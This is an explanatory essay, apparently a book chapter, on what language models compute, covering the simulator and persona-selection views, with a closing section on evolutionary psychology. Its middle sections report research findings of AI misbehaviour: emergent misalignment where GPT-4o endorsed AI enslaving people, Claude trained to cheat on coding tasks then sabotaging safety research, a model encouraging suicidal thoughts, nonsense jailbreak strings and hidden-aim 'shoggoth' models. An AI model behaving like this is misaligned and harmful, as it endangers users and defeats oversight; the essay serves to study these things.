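The example works against an explanation based only on next-token prediction. But defenders of the training objective would also mention the training text, and one model presumably learned from more text about baseball. McCoy and colleagues used both the objective and the text to predict GPT-4's errors. Grzankowski and colleagues add "token network mapping" to prediction, meaning the learned associations that let a model use many earlier tokens at once. These associations are part of how the network computes its learned function, so the argument doesn't specifically support explaining the model by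 its tasks.

A change that comes with post-training is better evidence for the task as an explanation. A base model tends to follow a question with more questions, as *Seven Perspectives on LLMs* illustrates, whereas an assistant normally answers and stops. We can predict this change from the fact that developers reward useful replies, but not from the pretraining text alone.

Grzankowski and colleagues also see a formal link between reinforcement learning and natural selection. Suppose a program gives two responses equally often, with rewards of 3 and 1. If each response's share grows in proportion to its reward, the shares become 75% and 25%. The same calculation describes two types of organism that start out equally common, one of which leaves three times as many offspring as the other.

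This comparison suits post-training better than pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies and developers reward some of them, while in pretraining the correct token comes from the document, whatever the model would have produced.

### Many tasks or one

One objection is that people use the same model for too many tasks for any of them to be what it computes. A cash register doesn't have this problem, because everyone in the shop wants the same sum from it. Shanahan lists summarising news articles, writing screenplays, solving logic puzzles and translating, and says that the model at the heart of every application does "just that one thing", generating likely continuations. Even a single prompt can serve different tasks. "The capital city of Poland is" might come from a geography student or from a linguist who wants to know what people usually write. If the capital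 had just moved to Kraków, the right answer would be "Kraków" for the student but still "Warsaw" for the linguist. Users and developers can also want different things, for example when a user asks for the insult about Boris Frump.

One reply is that general assistance is a single task. A reference librarian has one job, although every reader asks for something different. Similarly, an assistant's job could be to use a request and its context to give an answer that helps the person within limits the developers set. The student and the linguist should then get different answers, if the context shows what each wants. DeepSeek's decision to combine its specialists also makes sense if the company wanted one general assistant.

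The reply works, but it makes the mapping much less definite. Multiplication gives exactly one correct output for 347 × 28, while many different responses could help someone who asks for advice. Rubrics make the standard more explicit, but *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports that designing good ones is still difficult and largely manual. For some of the chat prompts in Olmo 3, the reward is the score that another model, Qwen3 32B, gives the response as its judge. If "helpful" means whatever gets a high score, the judge can never be wrong. We can allow for its mistakes by defining "helpful" as what really helps people, but then nobody can write down the full mapping.

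A helpful reply may even have to be false. Suppose a novelist wants a line of dialogue for a character who is bad at geography. Williams points out that a model could start from a country's real capital and deliberately name a different city to suit such a speaker. "The capital of Poland is Kraków" would be a good line for the character but a bad answer to a geography student.

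## Simulation as the answer: the model and the characters it produces

If a novelist has a model write a character who thinks Kraków is the capital of Poland, the character is wrong, but the model has made no mistake. Some researchers think this difference between a model and its characters shows what language models compute. On their view, a model simulates whoever or whatever would be producing the text, and the opinions, skills and errors in the text belong to the simulated writer or speaker rather than to the network.

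The pseudonymous researcher janus set out the best-known version in the essay *Simulators* (2022). The essay is about base models, mainly GPT-3, and came out shortly before ChatGPT.

### From prediction to simulation

janus starts from the ideal solution to the pretraining problem, which gives every token its true probability after the text so far. To find those probabilities, a predictor has to allow for the different ways the text could have come about. Suppose only two kinds of people write "What is 347 × 28?" on a line by itself. Worksheet writers, who make up 75% of them, put another question next 90% of the time and the answer 10% of the time. Tutors, the other 25%, do the reverse. The ideal predictor averages over the two:

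P(next | text) = Σ P(next | author, text) × P(author | text), summed over the possible authors

This gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 for another question and 0.30 for the answer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes base models this way, as mixtures of the people who might be writing.

janus calls the loop that generates text, one drawn token after another, a simulation, since it imitates a process unfolding over time. Each draw changes the odds on who is writing. If the program happens to draw the answer, the probability of a tutor rises from 25% to 75%, and the next question on the page has a 70% chance of getting an answer too. If it draws another question, the probability of a worksheet writer rises to 96%. Nobody asked for a tutor, but after a few lines the text may plainly be a tutor's.

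The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So if every prediction were perfect, the loop would produce each kind of document as often as it occurs in the text the developers sampled. janus concludes that as a model gets closer to this ideal, its output becomes harder to distinguish statistically from its training text.

The essay then compares the model to the laws of physics. The laws are the same everywhere, but what happens depends on the starting conditions. Likewise, the trained network stays fixed and the prompt supplies the conditions. janus thinks people who try one prompt and conclude that GPT-3 can't do something make the same mistake as someone who sees a student fail an exam and concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course. The student's pen moved according to those laws, but another student,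 subject to the same laws, may have passed.

janus calls the fixed rule the simulator and the things that develop under it simulacra. A prompt about a desperate smuggler can produce a simulacrum that plans routes and bribes. The same scene may contain a border guard who wants the opposite, and both disappear when the scene ends.

The orthogonality thesis is an older idea in AI theory that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus adds the assumption that agents can be predicted, and derives the prediction orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, a model "whose objective is prediction" can simulate agents that optimise for any objectives, to any degree of optimality up to a limit set by the model's power. For example, a network that can't find strong chess moves can't simulate a grandmaster, but one that can find them may still simulate a beginner. The thesis assumes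 that training has produced a network aimed at prediction, and it leaves open whether the network has goals of its own.

janus acknowledges that the comparison with physics is incomplete. A page of text leaves out most of what led its author to choose the next word. Several different "laws" might also fit the training text equally well and diverge elsewhere, as plus and quus do.

### Agent models and role play

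Jacob Andreas made a related argument the same year in *Language Models as Agent Models*. The writers of the training text contradict one another, so the text as a whole expresses no coherent set of beliefs. But a single document usually comes from somebody with particular beliefs and aims, and a model that can infer these from the opening will predict the rest better.

In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. The ending makes sense only given what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

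Andreas's claim is narrower than janus's because it concerns people who write with a purpose, whereas a simulacrum can be anything that text describes, including the weather. But Andreas also claims that the network forms and uses rough internal representations of an author's beliefs and goals. janus mostly describes what the loop produces, and that description could be true of a network without such representations.

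In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a chatbot playing twenty questions. The chatbot will say it has thought of an object, but there may be no particular object unless the system has written one down in hidden reasoning. If the user gives up and asks what it was, the chatbot will name something that fits its earlier answers, and it may name something else if the user regenerates the reply. They argue that calling this role play lets us keep using words such as "thinks" and "wants" for the character without taking them as literally true of the system. janus is wary of calling the model a role-player, because the word suggests somebody behind the character who enjoys playing roles, whereas janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which have nobody behind them.

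### The Assistant as one character among many

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues extends these ideas to chatbots. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across everything one speaker writes. A speaker can be formal at work and casual with friends and still have one persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict the behaviour.

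The theory's main claims are that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users mostly talk to. Developers could already get a rough assistant from a base model by giving it a transcript of a helpful conversation to continue. Marks and colleagues think that post-training changes who the Assistant is, but that the model is still simulating a character.

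A post-trained model still seems to predict documents when a request arrives without the usual chat formatting. Given only "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with several lines of metadata from a Python notebook instead of writing a poem, as if the request had been a line in that file.

The theory also includes a rule for predicting the effects of further training. If developers train a model to give a certain reply to a prompt, we should ask what sort of character would give that reply, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character in other situations too.

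### Insecure code and old bird names

The most surprising result that the rule would explain is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault produces many kinds of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) after training GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with replies that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including some that favoured AI enslaving people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

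On the persona selection account, the flawed code was evidence about who was writing it. We can see how with some invented numbers for three kinds of author:

| Kind of author | Share before training | Chance of adding the flaw unasked | Share after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 80% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Careless | 19% | 20% | 87% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 11% |

In the table, carelessness is by far the most likely explanation for the insecure code, but the share of malicious authors still rises from 1% to 11%. The theory therefore predicts a rise compared with the original model. This helps answer the objection that, because most people who write insecure code are careless, defenders could have said the theory also predicted a model that stayed harmless. The theory doesn't predict how large the rise will be, because nobody has measured the numbers that would go in the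 table.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. Someone who uses old bird names is more likely than most to be writing in that period, so it is hard to see how the theory could have predicted the opposite in this case.

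Betley and colleagues also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed replies were the same, but the broad misalignment did not appear. Later researchers turned this into a technique called inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. All three kinds of author in the table will write insecure code if somebody asks for it, so they become equally likely to produce it, and their shares stay at 80%, 19% and 1%.

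Anthropic saw a similar effect when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Marks and colleagues report that Claude also began sabotaging safety research and expressing a desire for world domination, but that this didn't happen when Claude was asked to cheat during training. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

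Training on descriptions of a character, without demonstrations, can also change the character a model produces. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so that it could have copied.

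These results support treating training examples as evidence about a character, at least roughly. A stricter version of the idea is that all later training only updates the probabilities of different authors and leaves the network otherwise unchanged. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong.

### Representations of the Assistant and other characters

If the Assistant is a refined version of characters from the training text, the network should represent it much as it represents them. *The Assistant Axis* tested this. According to Anthropic's description, the researchers had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) adopt 275 character types, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and recorded their internal activity for each one. One direction in this activity distinguished the Assistant from most other characters. The Assistant was at one end,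 near helpful human professionals, and shifting the activity toward the other end made the models stop behaving as AI assistants.

Marks and colleagues point out that the same direction exists in the base versions of these models, where it seems to represent helpful people. Post-training therefore didn't have to create it. Post-training also doesn't reliably keep the model near the Assistant's end of the direction. In one test in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model's activity drifted away from that end as the conversation went on, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within a normal range reduced the harm.

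Wang and colleagues (2025) connect these representations to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They found a feature that became more active after training on bad examples. Strengthening it made the model's answers more misaligned, and suppressing it made them less so. In ordinary pretraining documents, the same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

Such representations also appear very early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions corresponding to four character traits in OLMo-3 formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Those early directions remained largely effective for steering the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the traits were expressed, mostly during direct preference optimization, but did not remove the directions.

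*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claims further support from simple classifiers that read emotion from a network's activity and work equally well on base and post-trained models. This is weaker evidence than the steering experiments, because those changed what the model did. A reader can recognise the emotion in a passage without simulating anybody who feels it, and a network could do the same.

Even those experiments may overstate how much a post-trained model reuses representations from pretraining. Marks and colleagues point out that reused representations may be easier for researchers to interpret than ones that post-training creates, in which case researchers will mostly find the reused ones. One study did find features specific to the post-trained model. They made up less than 1% of the features and often involved refusals or questions about the model's own emotions.

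### Mistakes no character would make

AI assistants sometimes produce answers unlike anything a person would say. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it checked the sum correctly in its reasoning but answered that the equation was incorrect, then apologised and corrected itself.

Marks and colleagues explain such cases with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have used the number in a coded message to readers that has nothing to do with the character. Marks and colleagues argue that only something like the coded message would count against their theory, and that a model's odd mistakes are more likely to come from the limits of the "author", which here is the network. In the case of 3 + 5, they suggest that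 the network may have combined the belief that the Assistant is knowledgeable with the belief that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

Marks and colleagues say something similar about strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with harmful requests. Researchers find these strings by searching for text that makes the reply begin with agreement. It is hard to believe that the strings would persuade any character, so Marks and colleagues compare using them to getting the author drunk.

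Each of these explanations is reasonable on its own, but together they make the theory hard to disprove. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and strange behaviour shows only that the author is limited, very little behaviour can count against it. The theory needs tests in which a capable network simulating the Assistant should behave differently from a network doing something else.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) describes one such test. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B on invented documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim, even though the claim is false. A model that predicts what Qwen3 would say should then act as though the claim were true. Qwen3-32B did so to a moderate extent when the false belief was harmless, much less when the belief could hurt the user, and not at all when the statement appeared in the prompt instead of the training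 documents.

A model that only predicted its persona should have adopted the beliefs more consistently. A sensible character who reads that one of its beliefs is false will probably give it up, so the result for prompts is weaker evidence against pure persona prediction than it seems. The difference between harmless and harmful beliefs is more informative. It could mean that post-training gave the network standards that don't depend on what it predicts Qwen3 would say, or that the network already strongly predicted that Qwen3 wouldn't hurt users and a few documents weren't enough to change that.

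### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour we could predict if we knew everything about the Assistant. At one extreme is the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral engine and every aim in the output belongs to a character. At the other is the shoggoth view, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction that internet users often draw wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them.

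Post-training might also produce something in between, a simple mechanism that switches characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system as a whole misleads the user although neither character has lied, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never gets the question. We could not discover this by studying only the two characters, because we would also have to know about the switch.

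An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these views apart. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user proposes to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the Assistant will calculate a dice probability, one of Claude's favourite kinds of task. If it lands tails, the Assistant will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message ends just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

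| View | What shapes the text besides the Assistant | Explanation of the coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral engine | The Assistant's traits leak into text by other speakers |
| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant appears | The model has learned to expect stories that go the Assistant's way |
| Shoggoth | The network's own aims | The network has acquired preferences that match the Assistant's |

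All three views can explain the bias, so the experiment doesn't show which is right. But it is good evidence that a post-trained model is no longer a pure predictor of human text, because how a real coin lands doesn't depend on what the Assistant would prefer.

### Predicting a writer can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks that comparing language models to imitators understates what their training demands. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he imagines a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes, such as 10,063, 347, 29. The writer only had to multiply two primes, but a model predicting the text is given the product first and has to factorise it. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but there is no known practical way to factorise the product on an ordinary computer.

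Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, but a predictor would have to work it out beforehand. Making a slip of the pen takes no skill, but predicting which slip someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, that we should therefore be surprised if models ended up thinking like humans, and that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors".

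The argument refutes the claim that a model trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it, since the loss would still go down if the model could factorise better than they could. But janus didn't make that claim. Under the prediction orthogonality thesis, the model's power limits its characters, but the model can be much more capable than the character it is simulating. The thesis fits Yudkowsky's own example of an actress who knows somebody well enough to reproduce their errors without being as error-prone herself.

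Several replies to Yudkowsky's essay also object to drawing conclusions about the finished network from its training task. We can learn what training rewards from the difficulty of the ideal solution, but not how close any network has come to that solution or how it got there. People also have tasks they could do better if they were cleverer.

The argument is more damaging to a literal reading of "simulator", in which the network re-enacts the writer's thoughts. Re-enactment would not help with the primes, because the writer started from the two primes and the predictor doesn't have them. A network that did well on such lines would have to use a method that the writer never used.

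### Whether "simulator" adds anything to "predictor"

Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubts that calling a model a simulator adds much to saying that it predicts which token would come next in its training data. The framing may even mislead. *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* describes asking a model to review films that don't exist in the voice of fictional characters known for their honesty. If the model were simulating honest characters, we might expect them to admit that they hadn't heard of the film, but the model wrote the reviews. We would expect this from a model that predicts text, because a text that starts out as a film review usually goes on to review the film.

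A defender of simulation can reply that the model was simulating the whole document, and that the author of such a document would have invented a review. This is a fair reply, but to make it the defender has to ask what text would come next, as Barnes does.

In *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the word "simulator" suggests a single simulated world rather than a spread of possibilities. He gave a model the opening of a news story in which the politician John McCain has been seen bartending at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned a fairly high probability to the story being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, but it is unlikely to have narrowed the author down to one of the paper's writers. Defenders say they always had such a spread in mind, and the examples of the tutor and the worksheet writer show that the idea allows for it.

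The other problem Greenblatt raises is more serious. A good language model could be altered to give a probability of 1% at every step to a strange token that never occurs in real text, with the other probabilities scaled down to make room. The loss on real text would rise by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But when the model generates text, the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without drawing the strange one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Once that token has appeared, the model could do anything without affecting the loss, because no training document contains it.

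So a nearly perfect predictor can be a terrible simulator. Only a perfect predictor is guaranteed to produce realistic documents, and Greenblatt notes that in practice models left to keep generating text often get stuck repeating themselves. "Simulator" therefore means something more than "good predictor", because it implies that long stretches of generated text will stay realistic, which a low loss does not ensure.

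The word "simulator" also encourages people to expect a model to behave differently in different contexts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing to win. Given the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, it would play the best move it could find, whereas a model trained to predict records of games should try to continue as Carlsen would. "Predictor" implies this too if we remember that the training text came from many people, but "simulator" makes that hard to forget.

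### Long reinforcement learning

The essay described models trained only to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and a reward can favour behaviour that no character in the training text showed. Networks that started from random weights have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games, so skilled, goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a simulated person.

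Marks and colleagues give two reasons why it still might. The first reason is that post-training may mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, though the evidence for this is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining text, but in another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire skills that their base versions lacked. The second reason is that reusing a character is easy, because a model that can already simulate helpful experts needs only a small adjustment to become one, and gradient descent probably favours small adjustments.

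Both reasons become weaker as training gets longer and the tasks become less like what people do. For example, nobody in the training text runs hundreds of factories at once from raw sensor readings. Marks and colleagues report that their theory did not seem to become less useful during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and they expect post-training to keep growing.

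They compare the reuse of characters to the way vertebrate forelimbs all descend from the same set of bones. The comparison also suggests how the theory could remain true but stop being useful. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper evolved from the same ancestral limb, but knowing about that limb would not tell us much about how either animal moves. An assistant might likewise descend from characters in the training text and resemble none of them.

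However, new training text contains a great deal about earlier assistants, so a habit that reinforcement learning produced in one model can become part of a familiar character for the next model to simulate.

### A new what, an old ideal or a mechanism

For a base model, "it simulates the writers" and "it predicts the text" specify the same ideal mapping, and the same outputs are errors under both. This is because a perfect predictor run in a loop produces documents at their true rates, and a model can produce them at those rates only if it predicts every step perfectly. But simulation describes what the network and the loop do together, and Greenblatt's strange token shows why that is worth describing separately.

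Andreas's version is a claim about mechanism, and the steering experiments support it. A direction that represents helpfulness belongs at Marr's level of representation and algorithm, as do the curves that Haiku uses to count the characters in a line of text. Representations of personality can't be the whole mechanism, because a network doesn't need them to calculate that "aluminum" won't fit on the line.

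The persona selection model comes closest to a new account of what a language model computes. According to this theory, an assistant maps a conversation to what one character would say, which may differ both from what people usually write and from what raters reward. If the Assistant is honest, flattering a user is out of character even when it would earn a high score. The theory can explain why this mapping was easy to learn, but whether it is a good one to compute depends on what developers and users want from an assistant.

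This standard is useful only if we can describe the Assistant without looking at the output we are judging. If the Assistant is whoever would have written what the model wrote, nothing can be out of character. Anthropic has published a description of the character it wants, Claude's constitution, but training can produce a different character. Training on the insecure code gave GPT-4o a character that nobody had described or asked for. Researchers therefore have to infer the trained Assistant's traits from its behavior in some situations and then check them in others.

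## Evolved minds: inclusive fitness or ecological tasks

Researchers who study evolved brains have a similar disagreement about whether to describe a brain by its selection criterion or by its tasks. Natural selection favours whatever helps genes to spread, so we could say that a brain works out how to spread its owner's genes. We could also say that it does many ordinary jobs, such as finding food and recognising relatives, which tended to help its owner's ancestors reproduce.

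### Hamilton's rule

A gene can spread by helping its carrier to reproduce. It can also spread by helping the carrier's relatives, who may have inherited the same gene. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton combined the two routes in a measure called inclusive fitness, which counts an organism's effects on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, with each relative weighted by relatedness. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act of help when

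rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains. Relatedness, r, is the probability that the relative carries a copy of a given gene in the helper because both inherited it from a common ancestor.

For full siblings r is 1/2, because any gene you carry came from one of your parents, who had a one in two chance of passing the same copy to your sister. Selection therefore favours helping her when b > 2c. Suppose you have one fewer child because you helped her, and she has three more. The net effect is 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so a tendency to give such help would spread. For a first cousin r is only 1/8, and the same help would have a net effect of 3/8 − 1 = −0.625. Selection favours helping a cousin only when b > 8c.

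### Natural selection as Marr's why

In *From Function to Structure* (1995), the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby use Marr's scheme to study evolved brains. Marr explained why a cash register adds by what shoppers feel is a fair bill. Cosmides and Tooby think his explanation is incomplete, because those feelings come from a brain that natural selection shaped. Buying groceries is a form of social exchange, in which people cooperate for mutual benefit. Social exchange occurs in all human cultures and seems to go back at least two million years.

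Mathematical models suggest that social exchange can't evolve unless individuals can detect cheats and stop dealing with them. Cosmides and Tooby (1994) point out in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* that the need to detect cheats would also have explained parts of the cash register that have nothing to do with addition, such as the drawer that locks between sales and the second roll of paper that records each sale where the clerk can't alter it.

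They argue that a computational theory of an evolved mechanism should describe an adaptive problem, a problem that recurred over many generations and whose solution tended to promote reproduction. The problem defines what the mechanism has to do. Natural selection explains why the mechanism does it, since ancestors who solved the problem left more descendants.

Hamilton's rule is the main example. An animal that helps its relatives in line with the rule must find out which animals are its relatives, how closely related they are, and how much helping would reduce its own reproductive success and increase theirs. Different species may get this information in different ways. Vampire bats help relatives only by regurgitating blood for them, so a bat could estimate both effects from the volume of blood.

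The rule defines which behaviour counts as adaptive, but it is not a complete computational theory, as Cosmides and Tooby acknowledged in *From Evolution to Behavior* (1987). A complete theory must also specify what information the animal can get and what its brain has to do with that information.

### Why brains do not compute fitness

The 1987 paper describes an imaginary animal whose only decision rule is to do whatever will produce the most grandchildren. The animal has to choose between eating fruit and faeces. It can't live two lives, one on each diet, and compare the results. It could watch other animals, but many things besides diet affect how many grandchildren they have, and it would have to wait two generations for the count. It could decide at once if faeces smelled disgusting to it. But dung flies like that smell, so an animal that finds it disgusting has built-in knowledge about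 food and is using that instead of counting grandchildren.

Natural selection can favour responses that no individual could learn from experience. For example, many plants contain toxins that an adult's liver can handle but that may harm an embryo. A woman who miscarries cannot tell which meal, if any, was responsible. But if stronger food aversions in early pregnancy saved even a small proportion of embryos, women who had them would on average have left more descendants. Cosmides and Tooby accept Margie Profet's hypothesis that this is why pregnancy causes nausea.

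Another argument is that fitness requires different behaviour in different situations. An animal should avoid its close relatives as mates, help them when the benefit is large enough and keep away from them when it has an infectious disease. No single error signal covers all three. Cosmides and Tooby compare "maximise your fitness" to the commandment to love your neighbour. They say that people needed the Talmud as well as the commandment to work out who should pay when a neighbour's ox falls into their pit.

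*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that the conditions an animal faces today can't explain the design of its brain, because selection shaped that design in earlier generations. A mechanism works well now only to the extent that the present resembles the past. We should therefore expect an animal to be good at problems that were common and important for its ancestors, and much less good at new ones.

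These arguments make it very hard to believe that any animal decides what to do by estimating its inclusive fitness. They give less support to Cosmides and Tooby's stronger conclusion, that the mind resembles a Swiss army knife, with many specialised tools. An animal might be born with a few likes and dislikes, such as a liking for sweetness and a dislike of pain, and use one general method of learning to pursue or avoid things accordingly, without computing fitness. Cosmides and Tooby would count these built-in tastes as specialised knowledge, but then their argument establishes only that a mind needs some specialised parts, not many.

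They also relied on Noam Chomsky's argument that no general-purpose learning mechanism could acquire the grammar of a language under natural conditions. Language models have weakened this example because they learn to write grammatical English by a fairly general method, though they need far more words than any child hears.

### Adaptation executors

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, concluded that we should think of organisms as adaptation executors, not fitness maximisers. They give the example of Susan, who salts her eggs. They would ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt, and how well it matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any when our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Someone who thinks that people maximise fitness would instead ask how the salt helps Susan to reproduce, though it may do nothing for her fitness.

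In *Toward Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, Tooby and Cosmides (2000) explain in the same way why a baby cries when her parents leave her alone in the dark. Crying would have protected her from hyenas where our species evolved, even though there are none in the suburbs.

An adaptation executor can still have goals. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that some mechanisms pursue goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They deny only that maximising fitness is one of them.

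The slogan may seem to confuse how a system works with what it achieves. A chess computer only executes instructions, but we can still predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. Tooby and Cosmides could reply that a chess program scores each position and looks for moves that raise the score, whereas brains probably contain no comparable estimate of fitness. But a computational-level description doesn't require an internal score, since a cash register can add without representing the rules of a fair bill. To decide whether "it maximises fitness" describes an animal well, we therefore need to look at its behaviour in cases where maximising fitness and following the evolved mechanism would lead to different choices.

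### Recognising relatives

Kin detection is such a case. To follow Hamilton's rule, an animal needs an estimate of r, but it can't inspect anyone's genes. Cosmides and Tooby suggest several cues people could use to recognize a sibling: being nursed by the same woman, living together for the first three years of life, or the other child's looking or smelling like their mother. Resemblance to oneself is a less plausible cue because our ancestors had no mirrors.

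A good cue has to be common among relatives and rare among everyone else, at least in the conditions where the mechanism evolved. If cousins had usually grown up together too, living together would not have distinguished siblings from cousins, and anyone who relied on it to identify siblings would have overestimated a cousin's relatedness by a factor of four.

Israeli kibbutzim, or collective farms, raised unrelated children together in small groups, which created an unplanned test of whether growing up together affects attraction. In 1971 Joseph Shepher published a study of nearly 3,000 marriages among people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same childhood group, and none of those couples had been together throughout the first six years of life. Social pressure could also have discouraged such marriages, so the count alone doesn't show that lack of attraction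 was the reason. But Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, report considerable evidence from different cultures that people tend not to be attracted to those they grew up with, although other features of a society can affect how strongly this tendency shows.

The same estimate of kinship may affect other behaviour. *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2015) attributes both incest avoidance and love for family members to mechanisms for recognising kin.

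If shared upbringing does reduce attraction, the kibbutz marriages show how much depends on which description we choose:

| Description of the mechanism | What it implies about unrelated people who grew up together and feel no attraction |
|---|---|
| It reduces attraction to people who shared one's early childhood | The mechanism has worked correctly |
| It identifies close relatives, so that people avoid them as mates | The mechanism has mistaken strangers' children for siblings |
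| It maximises inclusive fitness | Two people have lost a possible mate for no genetic benefit |

Of these descriptions, "identifying relatives" explains the result best. It shows why shared upbringing was a helpful cue for most of human history and why it misleads people on a kibbutz. If people simply maximised their fitness, those who knew they were unrelated should have ignored having grown up together.

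### Detecting cheats

Cosmides used a puzzle, the Wason selection task, to look for a mechanism that people might have evolved for social exchange. In one version, an astrologer claims that all Leos are brave. Four cards each have a person's star sign on one side and "brave" or "coward" on the other. The visible sides read "Leo", "Virgo", "brave" and "coward", and people have to say which cards they need to turn over to check the claim. The answer is "Leo" and "coward", since only a cowardly Leo would prove the astrologer wrong. Cosmides and Tooby report that fewer than 10% of people usually solve problems like this.

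They then consider a rule that only people with a tattooed face may eat cassava root. Here we need to check the people who are eating cassava and those without tattoos. The logic is the same and the custom is unfamiliar, but 70% to 90% of people solve such problems. Cosmides and Tooby think this is because someone who eats cassava without a tattoo is cheating by taking a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. They had predicted the effect from the mathematical models of social exchange.

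The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd argues in *Evolutionary Psychology* (1999) that the experiments don't rule out a rival theory by Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak. In their theory, people learn general patterns of reasoning about permission and obligation from experience, then apply them to rules such as "To do A, you must first do P". This would also explain success on the cassava problem.

Cosmides claimed that the theories differ because only hers requires an exchange of costs and benefits. But she counted meeting any requirement as a cost, so Lloyd thinks the difference is largely a matter of words. For example, people are allowed to give blood only if they are HIV-negative, but being HIV-negative is not a cost to them.

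Later experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug supported part of Cosmides's theory. A rule of social exchange was not enough to help people reason well. It also mattered whether the story made them someone the other party could cheat. Lloyd accepts this as evidence of a special ability to detect cheats, but points out that it doesn't show whether people evolved the ability or learned it. Gigerenzer and Hug noted that one could have predicted their result from research on how children come to understand deception.

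Lloyd also complains that nobody tested whether differences in the ability correlated with differences in fitness, as she would expect in a study of an adaptation. Cosmides and Tooby had already explained why they use a different standard. Once a gene has spread to the whole species, there are no differences left to compare, and Tooby and Cosmides observe that most of an organism's complex design is shared across the species in this way. They instead look for a feature that is typical of the species and so well suited to an adaptive problem that we can't explain it better as a by-product.

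That standard works well for the eye, which has thousands of parts that work together. The cheater-detection experiments provide much less evidence of design, and learning could explain much of it. In 2002, Valerie Stone and colleagues offered a stronger reply to Cheng and Holyoak. They described a patient with brain damage who had trouble with rules of social exchange but not with rules about taking precautions. A single mechanism for reasoning about permission and obligation would not easily explain that difference, though the case doesn't show whether separate mechanisms evolved or developed through learning.

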